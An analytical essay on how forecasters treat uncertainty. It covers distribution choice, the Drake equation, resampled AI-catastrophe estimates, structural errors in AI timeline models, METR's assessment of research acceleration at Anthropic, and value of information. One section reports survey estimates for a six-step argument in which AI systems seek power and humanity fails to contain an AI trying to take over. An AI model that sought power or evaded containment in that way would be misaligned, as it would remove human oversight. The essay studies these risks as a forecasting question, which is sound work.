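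Most of the difference in diversion comes from the answers themselves, because the economic model added at most 0.13 percentage points to them. The twelve answers contain less information than twelve independent experts would provide, because the same model, when asked again, mostly repeated its earlier view. The Claude and GPT estimates of diversion ran from 1% to about 2%, and the Gemini and Grok estimates from 4% to 6.5%. The models also interpreted the question differently, with some counting manipulated tests within a firm and others counting actions against shared systems.

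The models' central estimates for the chance of a loss at 10% diversion ranged from 0.5% to 2.5%, but their upper estimates ranged from 8% to 30%. The models also wrote 36 scenarios. Two imply no diversion, and therefore no common loss, while two others imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The exercise is a quick way to find assumptions worth testing, but agreement among the models would be weak evidence that an estimate is right.

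### One range, three distributions

Suppose an expert says a research step will take between 0.1 and 10 years. A uniform distribution makes every duration in that range equally likely. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line to a chosen peak, here one year, and then falls. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so half its probability lies between 0.1 and 1 year and half between 1 and 10 years.

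| Distribution | 90% band | Median | Mean | Chance of under 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.6 to 9.5 years | 5.1 years | 5.1 years | 9% |
| Triangular, peak at 1 | 0.8 to 7.9 years | 3.3 years | 3.7 years | 9% |
| Log-uniform | 0.13 to 7.9 years | 1 year | 2.2 years | 50% |

A modeller can go wrong by treating the peak of a triangular distribution as a central estimate. The most likely value here is one year, but 91% of the draws are longer because the range extends much further above the peak than below it.

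A uniform distribution isn't neutral either. The same expert could have described the speed of the work instead of its duration, giving a range of 0.1 to 10 steps a year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of finishing within a year is 91%, compared with 9% if every duration is equally likely. The log-uniform distribution gives 50% either way, so it is a better starting point when a range covers several orders of magnitude and nobody has reason to prefer one end. It still assumes that 0.1 to 0.2 years is as likely as 5 to 10.

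All three distributions rule out anything above 10 years. This is correct if 10 years is the maximum possible value, but people often give the highest value they consider reasonable, not the highest possible. If the expert meant 0.1 to 10 as a 90% interval, a lognormal distribution with that interval has a 5% chance of more than 10 years and a 1% chance of more than 26. The triangular distribution also gives little probability to values near the ends of the range, with only a 1% chance of a value above 9 years.

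Treating experts' 90% intervals as hard limits excludes more combinations of values as the number of inputs grows. With six independent inputs, the chance that at least one lies outside its interval is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so the modeller excludes almost half of the combinations that the experts considered possible.

### What distributions did to the Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of intelligent life elsewhere and the lack of any sign of it. Many discussions of it use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

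N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R∗ is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect. L is how many years a civilisation remains detectable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox largely results from using a single value for each factor.

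"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy model in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each of 100 billion stars. Each factor could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If all nine are fixed at 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the factors are instead drawn at random from that range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases.

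The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median falls to about 9, and some draws are so low that the galaxy is probably empty. A low parameter value applies to every star, so having 100 billion stars does not average out the uncertainty.

Sandberg and colleagues then used published estimates of the Drake factors. They picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting estimates of the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million, which on its own would make it seem almost impossible that we are alone. But the median was 100, and 30% of the results were below 1, which puts the probability that we are alone at roughly 30%.

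### Applying the same method to AI catastrophe

An essay from 2022 applied this resampling to the risk of an AI catastrophe. It used a six-step argument adapted from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, including the steps that people have strong incentives to build powerful AI, that aligning it is hard, that some systems seek power and that humanity fails to stop them. The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each simulation picked one person's probability for each step and multiplied the six.

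After 5,000 simulations, the headline risk was 1.6%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave one of 50% or more. The author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should try to find out whether we do. The most useful question seemed to be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the others put it at roughly one in two.

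The headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and the ordinary mean of the same simulations is 9.6%. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Someone betting on a single outcome should use the ordinary mean, 25.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%. The geometric mean has some support as a way of combining forecasts from people who have seen the same evidence. It is the wrong average for someone who has already settled on a distribution of possible risks and wants the probability of the event.

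This also weakens the analogy with the Fermi paradox. In that case, the same unknown factors apply to 100 billion stars, and the question is whether all of them fail to produce a civilisation. The AI argument concerns one event. If the steps are independent, the event's probability is the product of the steps' average probabilities, however wide the range around each average. Putting distributions on the steps can show which one most needs study, but it cannot by itself lower the estimate from 9.6% to 1.6%.

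Critics also objected to mixing answers from different people. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and another gives each step 99%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking one of the two experts' answers at random for each step gives an average of 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the low answers. This would make sense if the experts' errors were independent from step to step, but not if one expert were generally more worried about AI than the other.

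When the author kept each respondent's answers together instead of shuffling them, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%, though missing answers may explain part of the change. The author considered this tolerable for estimates that span orders of magnitude, but the effect is substantial, since shuffling had lowered the ordinary mean by almost half.

Another objection is that requiring all six steps to occur produces a low estimate even from people who have expressed no view, because six noncommittal answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%. If any one of six independent failures were enough for a catastrophe, the same answers would give 98%.

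### Is disagreement the same as uncertainty?

Both resampling exercises use the spread of people's estimates to measure uncertainty, which leaves out how unsure each person is. Suppose a modeller gives several experts equal weight. Their central estimates have a log standard deviation of 0.3, and each expert's own uncertainty has a log standard deviation of 0.5. By the law of total variance, the combined log standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58, but a modeller who collects only the central estimates would get 0.3.

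Sandberg and colleagues found a far larger gap in estimates of the number of civilisations. The published figures span 11 orders of magnitude. After considering the chemistry of how life begins, Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty about f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, covers at least 200 orders of magnitude on its own. A published range can be too narrow because the researchers behind it share a wrong assumption.

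Disagreement can also exaggerate uncertainty, since adding poorly informed people to a panel widens the spread of answers without making the parameter any less certain. Choosing people because they disagree can have the same effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts, chosen for their disagreement about the danger AI poses over the next century. This selection is good for investigating why people disagree, but it would make the spread of their answers a poor estimate of how uncertain the risk is.

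### Distributions, bounds or no numbers?

One reason to use a distribution is that a single value implicitly claims complete certainty, as Sandberg and colleagues point out. A distribution forces modellers to state how confident they are, and others can then find the mistake, as with Perrier's mild disasters. Touzet and colleagues add that scenarios without estimates of likelihood cannot support decisions that trade one risk against another. But they don't want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. In all five industries they compare, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events.

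The economist Charles Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, so analysts should first report the bounds that follow from the weakest assumptions. If 80% of people answer a survey and half of them say yes, the true share of the whole group is between 40% and 60%, depending on how the other 20% would have answered. Reporting 50% requires assuming that they would have said yes at the same rate.

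The bounds in the toy model at the start are 16 and 56 months. Getting the 90% band of 21 to 48 months also requires assuming that all values in each input's range are equally likely and that the two inputs are independent. A forecaster with no evidence for either assumption can defend only the wider range.

But bounds soon become too wide to help. In the nine-factor toy model, they allow anything from no civilisations to 51,200, and Pinter's 36 scenarios allow a loss probability from 0% to 83%. The ends of a range can also be guesses. Manski has suggested ways to choose without probabilities, such as picking the policy whose worst possible regret is smallest, but a far-fetched worst case can then determine the choice. Bounds are most useful when the same policy is best throughout the range. Otherwise, someone has to judge which part of the range is more likely, and a distribution at least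 makes that judgement explicit.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue, more radically, that governments should not use some of these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reissued with a new preface, they argue that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves" and that a forecaster needs a way to persuade a sceptic. Insurers can point to the accident records of similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from a reliable physical theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI.

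Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens particular people and companies, and owes them an explanation that a guess cannot provide. Both still accept that quantitative forecasts are usually a good thing, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts.

One answer is that policymakers can benefit from a forecasting exercise without trusting its final number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that much of the value comes from identifying the precursors to catastrophe, and that the exact distribution of forecasts matters less. A government that declines to act on an uncertain risk has also still judged that the risk doesn't justify acting, and leaving out the number makes that judgement harder to challenge. But this reply only supports stating a judgement openly, and Narayanan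 and Kapoor are right that reporting it to a decimal place can make it look like a measurement.

Their critique applies to some parameters of AI forecasting models much more than to others, and they describe the lack of comparable cases as a matter of degree. Researchers can check a range for the time-horizon doubling time against new models every few months, and they can measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The probability that a future agreement on AI breaks down is much closer to the extinction estimates, because forecasters have only loosely similar treaties to go on. For that parameter, showing the result at several stated probabilities is easier to defend than drawing the probability from a distribution that nobody can test.

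## Is it enough to vary the parameters inside one model?

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the parameters in a set of equations but uses the same equations in every run. Fixing the model, like fixing a parameter, leaves part of the total variance out of the forecast. The forecast omits the disagreement between models, however many parameter values are drawn.

Past data often can't show which model is right either. Suppose the time horizon of AI systems has doubled at a steady rate up to 10 hours. An exponential curve fits that record, but so does an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 hours, because the two stay within about 1% of each other up to that point. The exponential curve reaches ten working years after another 11 doublings, or about four years at 4.5 months each, while the S-shaped curve never does. If a forecaster uses only the exponential curve, every run will eventually reach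 that milestone, whichever plausible doubling time they try.

### Biological Anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such a system with the amount developers could afford each year, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecast date is when developers can afford the amount needed.

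Nobody knew how much computing power human-level AI would need, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. One of the lowest "anchors" was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation performed by all animals over the course of evolution, about 10^41. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, so these anchors implied a requirement between about ten and a billion billion times as large. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors to get a median date of around 2050.

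Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that the equations held up well. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and better algorithms acted as a measurable multiplier on it. Cotra also closely predicted how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, though she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

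Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later figure was about 200%. She therefore expected the computing power needed for a given result to halve every 32 months, when it was halving every seven or eight.

She started from a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which gave a halving time of 16 months. Older evidence from other fields suggested 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than the image study showed, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet aim directly at human-level AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for recent language models, with halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. Varying the halving time across the whole older range of 13 to 36 months would have excluded all three.

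The number was wrong for a structural reason, although it looks like a wrong number in a sound model. Cotra had used progress on an easy task to predict progress on a hard one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the task's difficulty, and the image test had become an easy one. Cotra had also warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

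The error is large enough to explain much of the late date. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in the retrospective, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year with Cotra's figure for algorithms and 10.8-fold with the later one. At constant rates, that correction alone would shorten a 30-year wait to about 20 years. The enormous range of the anchors did not guard against this error, because every anchor relied on the same pessimistic evidence about algorithms.

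Cotra's date itself is harder to score. The retrospective's claim that it is twenty years too late is based on a comparison with newer forecasts, which in early 2026 mostly ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's comparison but added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which describes a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples, a second analysis with more aggressive assumptions about the computing power needed, and a sensitivity analysis it calls "superficial".

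Two years later John Crox published a report card on the model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, faster than either Cotra or Davidson had assumed, and algorithmic progress was again the main reason. The AI Futures Project says that Davidson's model gave a date of 2040 with his original settings, and gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data.

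Adding a feedback loop to the equations brought the date forward by about ten years, and correcting the inputs brought it forward by roughly another ten. Sampling the original inputs ten thousand times could not show how much the loop mattered or how far off the growth rates were.

### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic supported it with the time-horizon model from the first section and a second, more detailed model. The latter estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part. The table gives each forecast's median and 80% band for when a superhuman coder will arrive.

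| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

For both Lifland and Jurkovic, changing the model moved the median by at most a year but the late end of the band by more than a decade.

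In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique, mainly of the accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland had given this curve a 45% probability. Its shape makes the current ability of AI almost irrelevant to the forecast date. Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a time horizon of ten years, about 16 doublings above the starting value of 15 minutes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches that horizon in 37 months. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead would require another 36 doublings but add only eight months, compared with 13 years at a constant pace.

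AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this test shouldn't change one input on its own. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, much weaker systems would also have a much longer current doubling time, so the whole curve should shift to a later date. The argument makes sense, but it doesn't establish how strong the acceleration is. Every accelerating run in the April model assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. At 5%, reaching the same ten-year horizon would take 51 months instead of 37.

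The project thinks it should have given the accelerating curve more than 45%. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. It also argues that long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, and that progress on general skills should carry over from one long task to another. Comparing tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks, Lifland estimated that each doubling takes 7% less progress than the one before. Comparing weeks with years, he estimated 30%. He regards both figures as rough guesses, and no curve with a single rate of acceleration can match both.

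The critique also uncovered a mistake that no choice of parameters would have fixed. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, its results matched the past poorly, largely because of a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up research. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. That fix, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the project itself, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The new median is still well inside his original range of 2025 to 2039, but the change matters to a reader who was using the forecast to prepare for 2027.

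### What changed in the December 2025 rebuild

The AI Futures Project then replaced the model altogether. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings accelerate and in September 2028 if they don't. The new one put it in December 2031. The project breaks down the larger of these differences, about five years, as follows:

| Change | Delay |
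|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Other revised inputs, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |

The first two rows are changes to the equations or the code, and they account for about three of the five years. The old model contained an unintended assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, which meant that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the rate of progress. It also left out the computing power that experiments need. A sensitivity analysis could not have identified that omission, because it ranks only the inputs a model contains.

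New measurements had a smaller effect. Slower-than-expected growth of the time horizon at 80% reliability explains 0.6 of a year, and the project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

However, better equations did not bring the model's forecast closer to the project's present view. In November 2026 the project forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. The old model's date of January 2027 is closer to that than the new model's December 2031, even though the old model had more mistakes. Those mistakes made AI arrive too early, which partly offset estimates of the pace of progress that the project has since raised. Correcting the mistakes without also raising those estimates could therefore make the forecast worse.

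### Adding doubt by hand

Lifland did not adopt the new model's output as his own forecast. The adjustment described in the second section delayed his median by about a year and a half and widened the gap between the median and the 90th percentile from about 31 years to about 53.

He had made a similar adjustment to the April 2025 forecast, giving 2030 when the model's median was December 2028. By December 2025, he thought 2030 had been the better estimate. He felt less need to move the new forecast later because he considered the new model better tested.

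Kokotajlo instead handled his doubts by keeping the model's median and widening the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2050. For the period after coding is automated, he thinks disagreements about how to build the model currently matter more than evidence about its parameters.

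Doubt about a model can also lead a forecaster to expect faster progress. Lifland put the chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years at 60%, up from 43%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy.

Only a manual adjustment can allow for mistakes nobody has found, but the forecaster has to guess the direction of those mistakes. Lifland moved his median later, which was the wrong direction judging by the project's forecasts of November 2026. His wider range has fared better, since its 10th percentile was mid-2027. If a forecaster has no particular reason to think a model is too fast or too slow, widening both ends of the range, as Kokotajlo did, is easier to defend than moving the median.

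### Were the forecasts too slow or too fast?

Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, scored recent AI forecasts in October 2026 and found most too slow. A month later, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work.

Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied task lengths more than 100 times those in the company data.

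Todd and Naam can both be right, because a forecaster may underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still overestimate what those scores mean for work.

Lifland and Jurkovic had expected some of this gap. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six months on real work, but he set the requirement 20 times higher, at ten years on METR's scale, because benchmark tasks are easier. If the true ratio is 33 or 41, the milestone is only about one doubling of the time horizon further away than he assumed, which would take a few months at recent rates.

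Naam's evidence on growth is more troubling for the forecasts. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's figure for real tasks rose much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the benchmark extrapolations would predict. If that continues, the ratio of benchmark to real performance will keep growing, and a model that represents it with a fixed number will be wrong whatever number the forecaster picks. But the comparison covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also give more capable systems harder work of the same length, which would hide part of the improvement.

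### How climate economists compared six models

Researchers in climate economics have measured both the disagreement between models and the uncertainty inside each one. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues varied the same three inputs in six models that link the economy to the climate (*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, 2018). The inputs were population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

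Some of the models are too slow to run thousands of times, so each team ran its model on a grid of five values per input, or 125 combinations, and the researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's results. For temperature, the formulas reproduced more than 99.5% of the variation. The researchers could then draw a million sets of inputs and calculate the outcomes almost instantly.

With very limited climate policy, the six models' median warming by 2100 ranged from 3.6 to 4.2 °C. The standard deviation within a typical model was 0.9 °C. Medians spanning 0.6 °C can have a standard deviation of at most 0.3 °C, so the differences between them would contribute no more than about a tenth of the total variance. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about parameters matters more than uncertainty about model structure.

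That conclusion depends on the output. Three of the models also estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the economic harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. One of them, FUND, gives values about a tenth of those from the other two, because it uses a different equation for the damage that warming causes. If the other two models are right, anyone who varied the parameters only within FUND would have produced a probability distribution with values far too low.

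The effect of a given input also differs between models. Raising climate sensitivity by 1 °C adds about 1 °C to warming by 2100 in the most responsive model and about 0.4 °C in the least responsive. A ranking of inputs by their influence in one model may therefore not hold in another.

Agreement among the six models is weaker evidence than it appears, since all of them start with a climate sensitivity close to 3 °C. Gillingham and colleagues list seven sources of uncertainty, including coding errors and mistaken theories, and say their study covers parameters and, to a limited extent, model structure. AI forecasts are probably more like estimates of the social cost of carbon than forecasts of temperature. Modellers have little data on how AI capability leads to automated research or how warming leads to economic damage, and they can choose very different equations for both.

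### Several models, averages and tests on the past

Adding a second model widens a forecast most when the first model's band is narrow. Suppose two equally credible models have means five years apart. Their disagreement adds 2.5² = 6.25 squared years to the variance. If each model has a standard deviation of 3 years, the combined standard deviation is 3.9 years, which is 30% larger. If each has a standard deviation of 10 years, the combined one is 10.3 years, which is 3% larger. This is why the five-year shift in the AI Futures Project's median could fall inside Lifland's old band and still matter a lot to someone planning for the next few years.

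The benefit also depends on how different the models are. In December 2025 the project compared its own forecast with several others. GATE gave 2034 with its median inputs, and Davidson's updated model gave the late 2020s or early 2030s. A much cruder method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it rivals the size of the world economy, gave the end of 2031. These dates are close together, but GATE and Davidson's model estimate the computing power needed in the same way, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

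Averaging has similar limits. Cotra averaged over anchors that shared one bad input. Lifland weighted three curves at 45%, 45% and 10%, but those weights were themselves weakly measured parameters. The project later decided the accelerating curve deserved more weight, while titotal thought it deserved less. An average also can't include an equation that nobody has written down, such as the missing one for experiments. Averaging is still better than picking one curve, provided readers can see the result for each curve as well as the average.

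Tests on past data are stricter than the other remedies and have found errors that those remedies missed. Crox could check Davidson's growth rates two years after the model appeared, long before anyone could check its predicted date for human-level AI. Running the *AI 2027* model backwards exposed a bug that had affected thousands of simulations, none of which had looked wrong.

Such a test is less useful for choosing between curves. Before the AI Futures Project fixed the bug, the constant-pace curve matched past time horizons fairly well and the accelerating curve poorly. After the fix, the accelerating curve matched them much better and the constant-pace curve worse. The project admits that the good match was luck, because it had not run the test before publishing, and it warns against relying on the past record, which is short and noisy and combines three different sets of tasks. Even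 a perfect match to that record would not show whether the trend will level off, as in the example of the S-shaped curve.

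## What would narrow the bands, and how can a wide one be used?

Researchers can sometimes replace a guessed parameter with a measured one. In November 2026 METR partly did this for the speed-up of AI progress inside a leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The result moved prominent forecasts by years, but it is less clear whether those forecasts became more certain.

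### How METR measured the speed-up

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined staff surveys, computing budgets and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, notes that the METR staff worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

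The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

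METR also based its overall judgement on the interviews and other internal evidence, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if the automation of more research tasks is already speeding up progress further.

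The cause of the speed-up is harder to measure than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but Brinsa reports that METR gave these polls little weight. Researchers who work faster may still have to wait for training runs, so research as a whole may speed up by less.

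Nobody has a good way to convert a speed-up in research labour into a speed-up in overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain the company then observed. The post argues instead that making research labour 40 times as fast would much more than double progress.

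### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

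That is a serious reason, but it leaves other forecasters with an estimate they can't recalculate. They can't test whether a different reading of the interviews or training data would give 1.3 instead of 2. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports criticism of METR for relying on the cooperation of the company it was assessing.

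An earlier disclosure shows how much a summary can leave out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

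### The forecasts moved, but did they narrow?

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that better evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they took METR's assessment to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

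The project left the model's equations and input distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because it implied slower growth between May and November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post by the blogger thezvi. Thezvi considers 2027 a real possibility but puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

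These figures show that the forecasts moved, but not that the bands narrowed, because a median can move by three years while the late end of the distribution stays where it was. The project's forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Probabilities that close to even suggest that they were still uncertain about this later milestone.

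Selecting futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 also treats that figure as known. Applying the same 80% to METR's 1.3 and 3 gives speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.4. To make the band reflect the quality of the measurement, a forecaster would keep futures across that whole range and give more weight to those near the middle. The model also gave the observed result a probability below 4%, so its equations may be wrong, and selecting among its runs cannot correct that. The project looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion.

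A measurement reduces variance on average, by the law of total variance, but a surprising result can increase it. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a slow model and 10% to a fast one, and their mean dates are five years apart. This disagreement adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 2.25 squared years to the variance. If new evidence is nine times as likely under the fast model, the weights become equal and the disagreement adds 6.25 squared years, so the evidence leaves the forecaster less sure of the date.

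### Other measurements that would help

Regular records from inside AI companies would help most with the questions that public benchmarks don't cover. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight.

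The breakdown by type of work is at least as useful for estimating tail complexity. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run and serve models. Tadepalli's model ranks tasks by length alone, so it cannot represent that difference. More data on long tasks would improve its estimate of the tail index but would not show whether length is the right measure of difficulty.

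OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publish such indicators. Comparable figures from several companies would also show whether one company's experience is typical. Naam makes little use of Anthropic data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

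The bands would narrow somewhat if forecasters agreed on what they were forecasting. Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review for RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a single definition, the wording of the question could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Those dates now look very late, but agreeing on a definition would remove the gap between them with little effort.

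### What is a measurement worth?

Tadepalli's analysis identifies efficiency growth as the measurement that would remove most uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion. Someone who has to pay for research also needs to know whether the result could change a decision. The value of information is the expected saving from deciding after learning something instead of before:

value of information = expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding after the result

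Suppose a harmful event has a 49% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. Preparing for it costs 40 and prevents the whole loss. Without more information, a planner should prepare, because 40 is less than the expected loss of 49. Now suppose a test can identify the 20% of cases in which the chance is zero. In those cases the planner saves the 40, so the test is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8. In the remaining cases the chance rises to 0.49/0.8, or about 61%, and the planner prepares as before.

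| Cost of preparing | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prepare | 2 |
| 40 | Prepare | 8 |
| 55 | Do nothing | 5 |
| 70 | Do nothing | 0 |

The test removes 24% of the variance in every row, yet its value ranges from 0 to 8. When preparing costs 10, the planner would prepare at almost any probability, so the test only occasionally saves a small sum. When preparing costs 70, even a 61% chance doesn't justify it, so neither result changes the decision. At that cost, a study that showed for certain whether the event would happen would still be worth 14.7.

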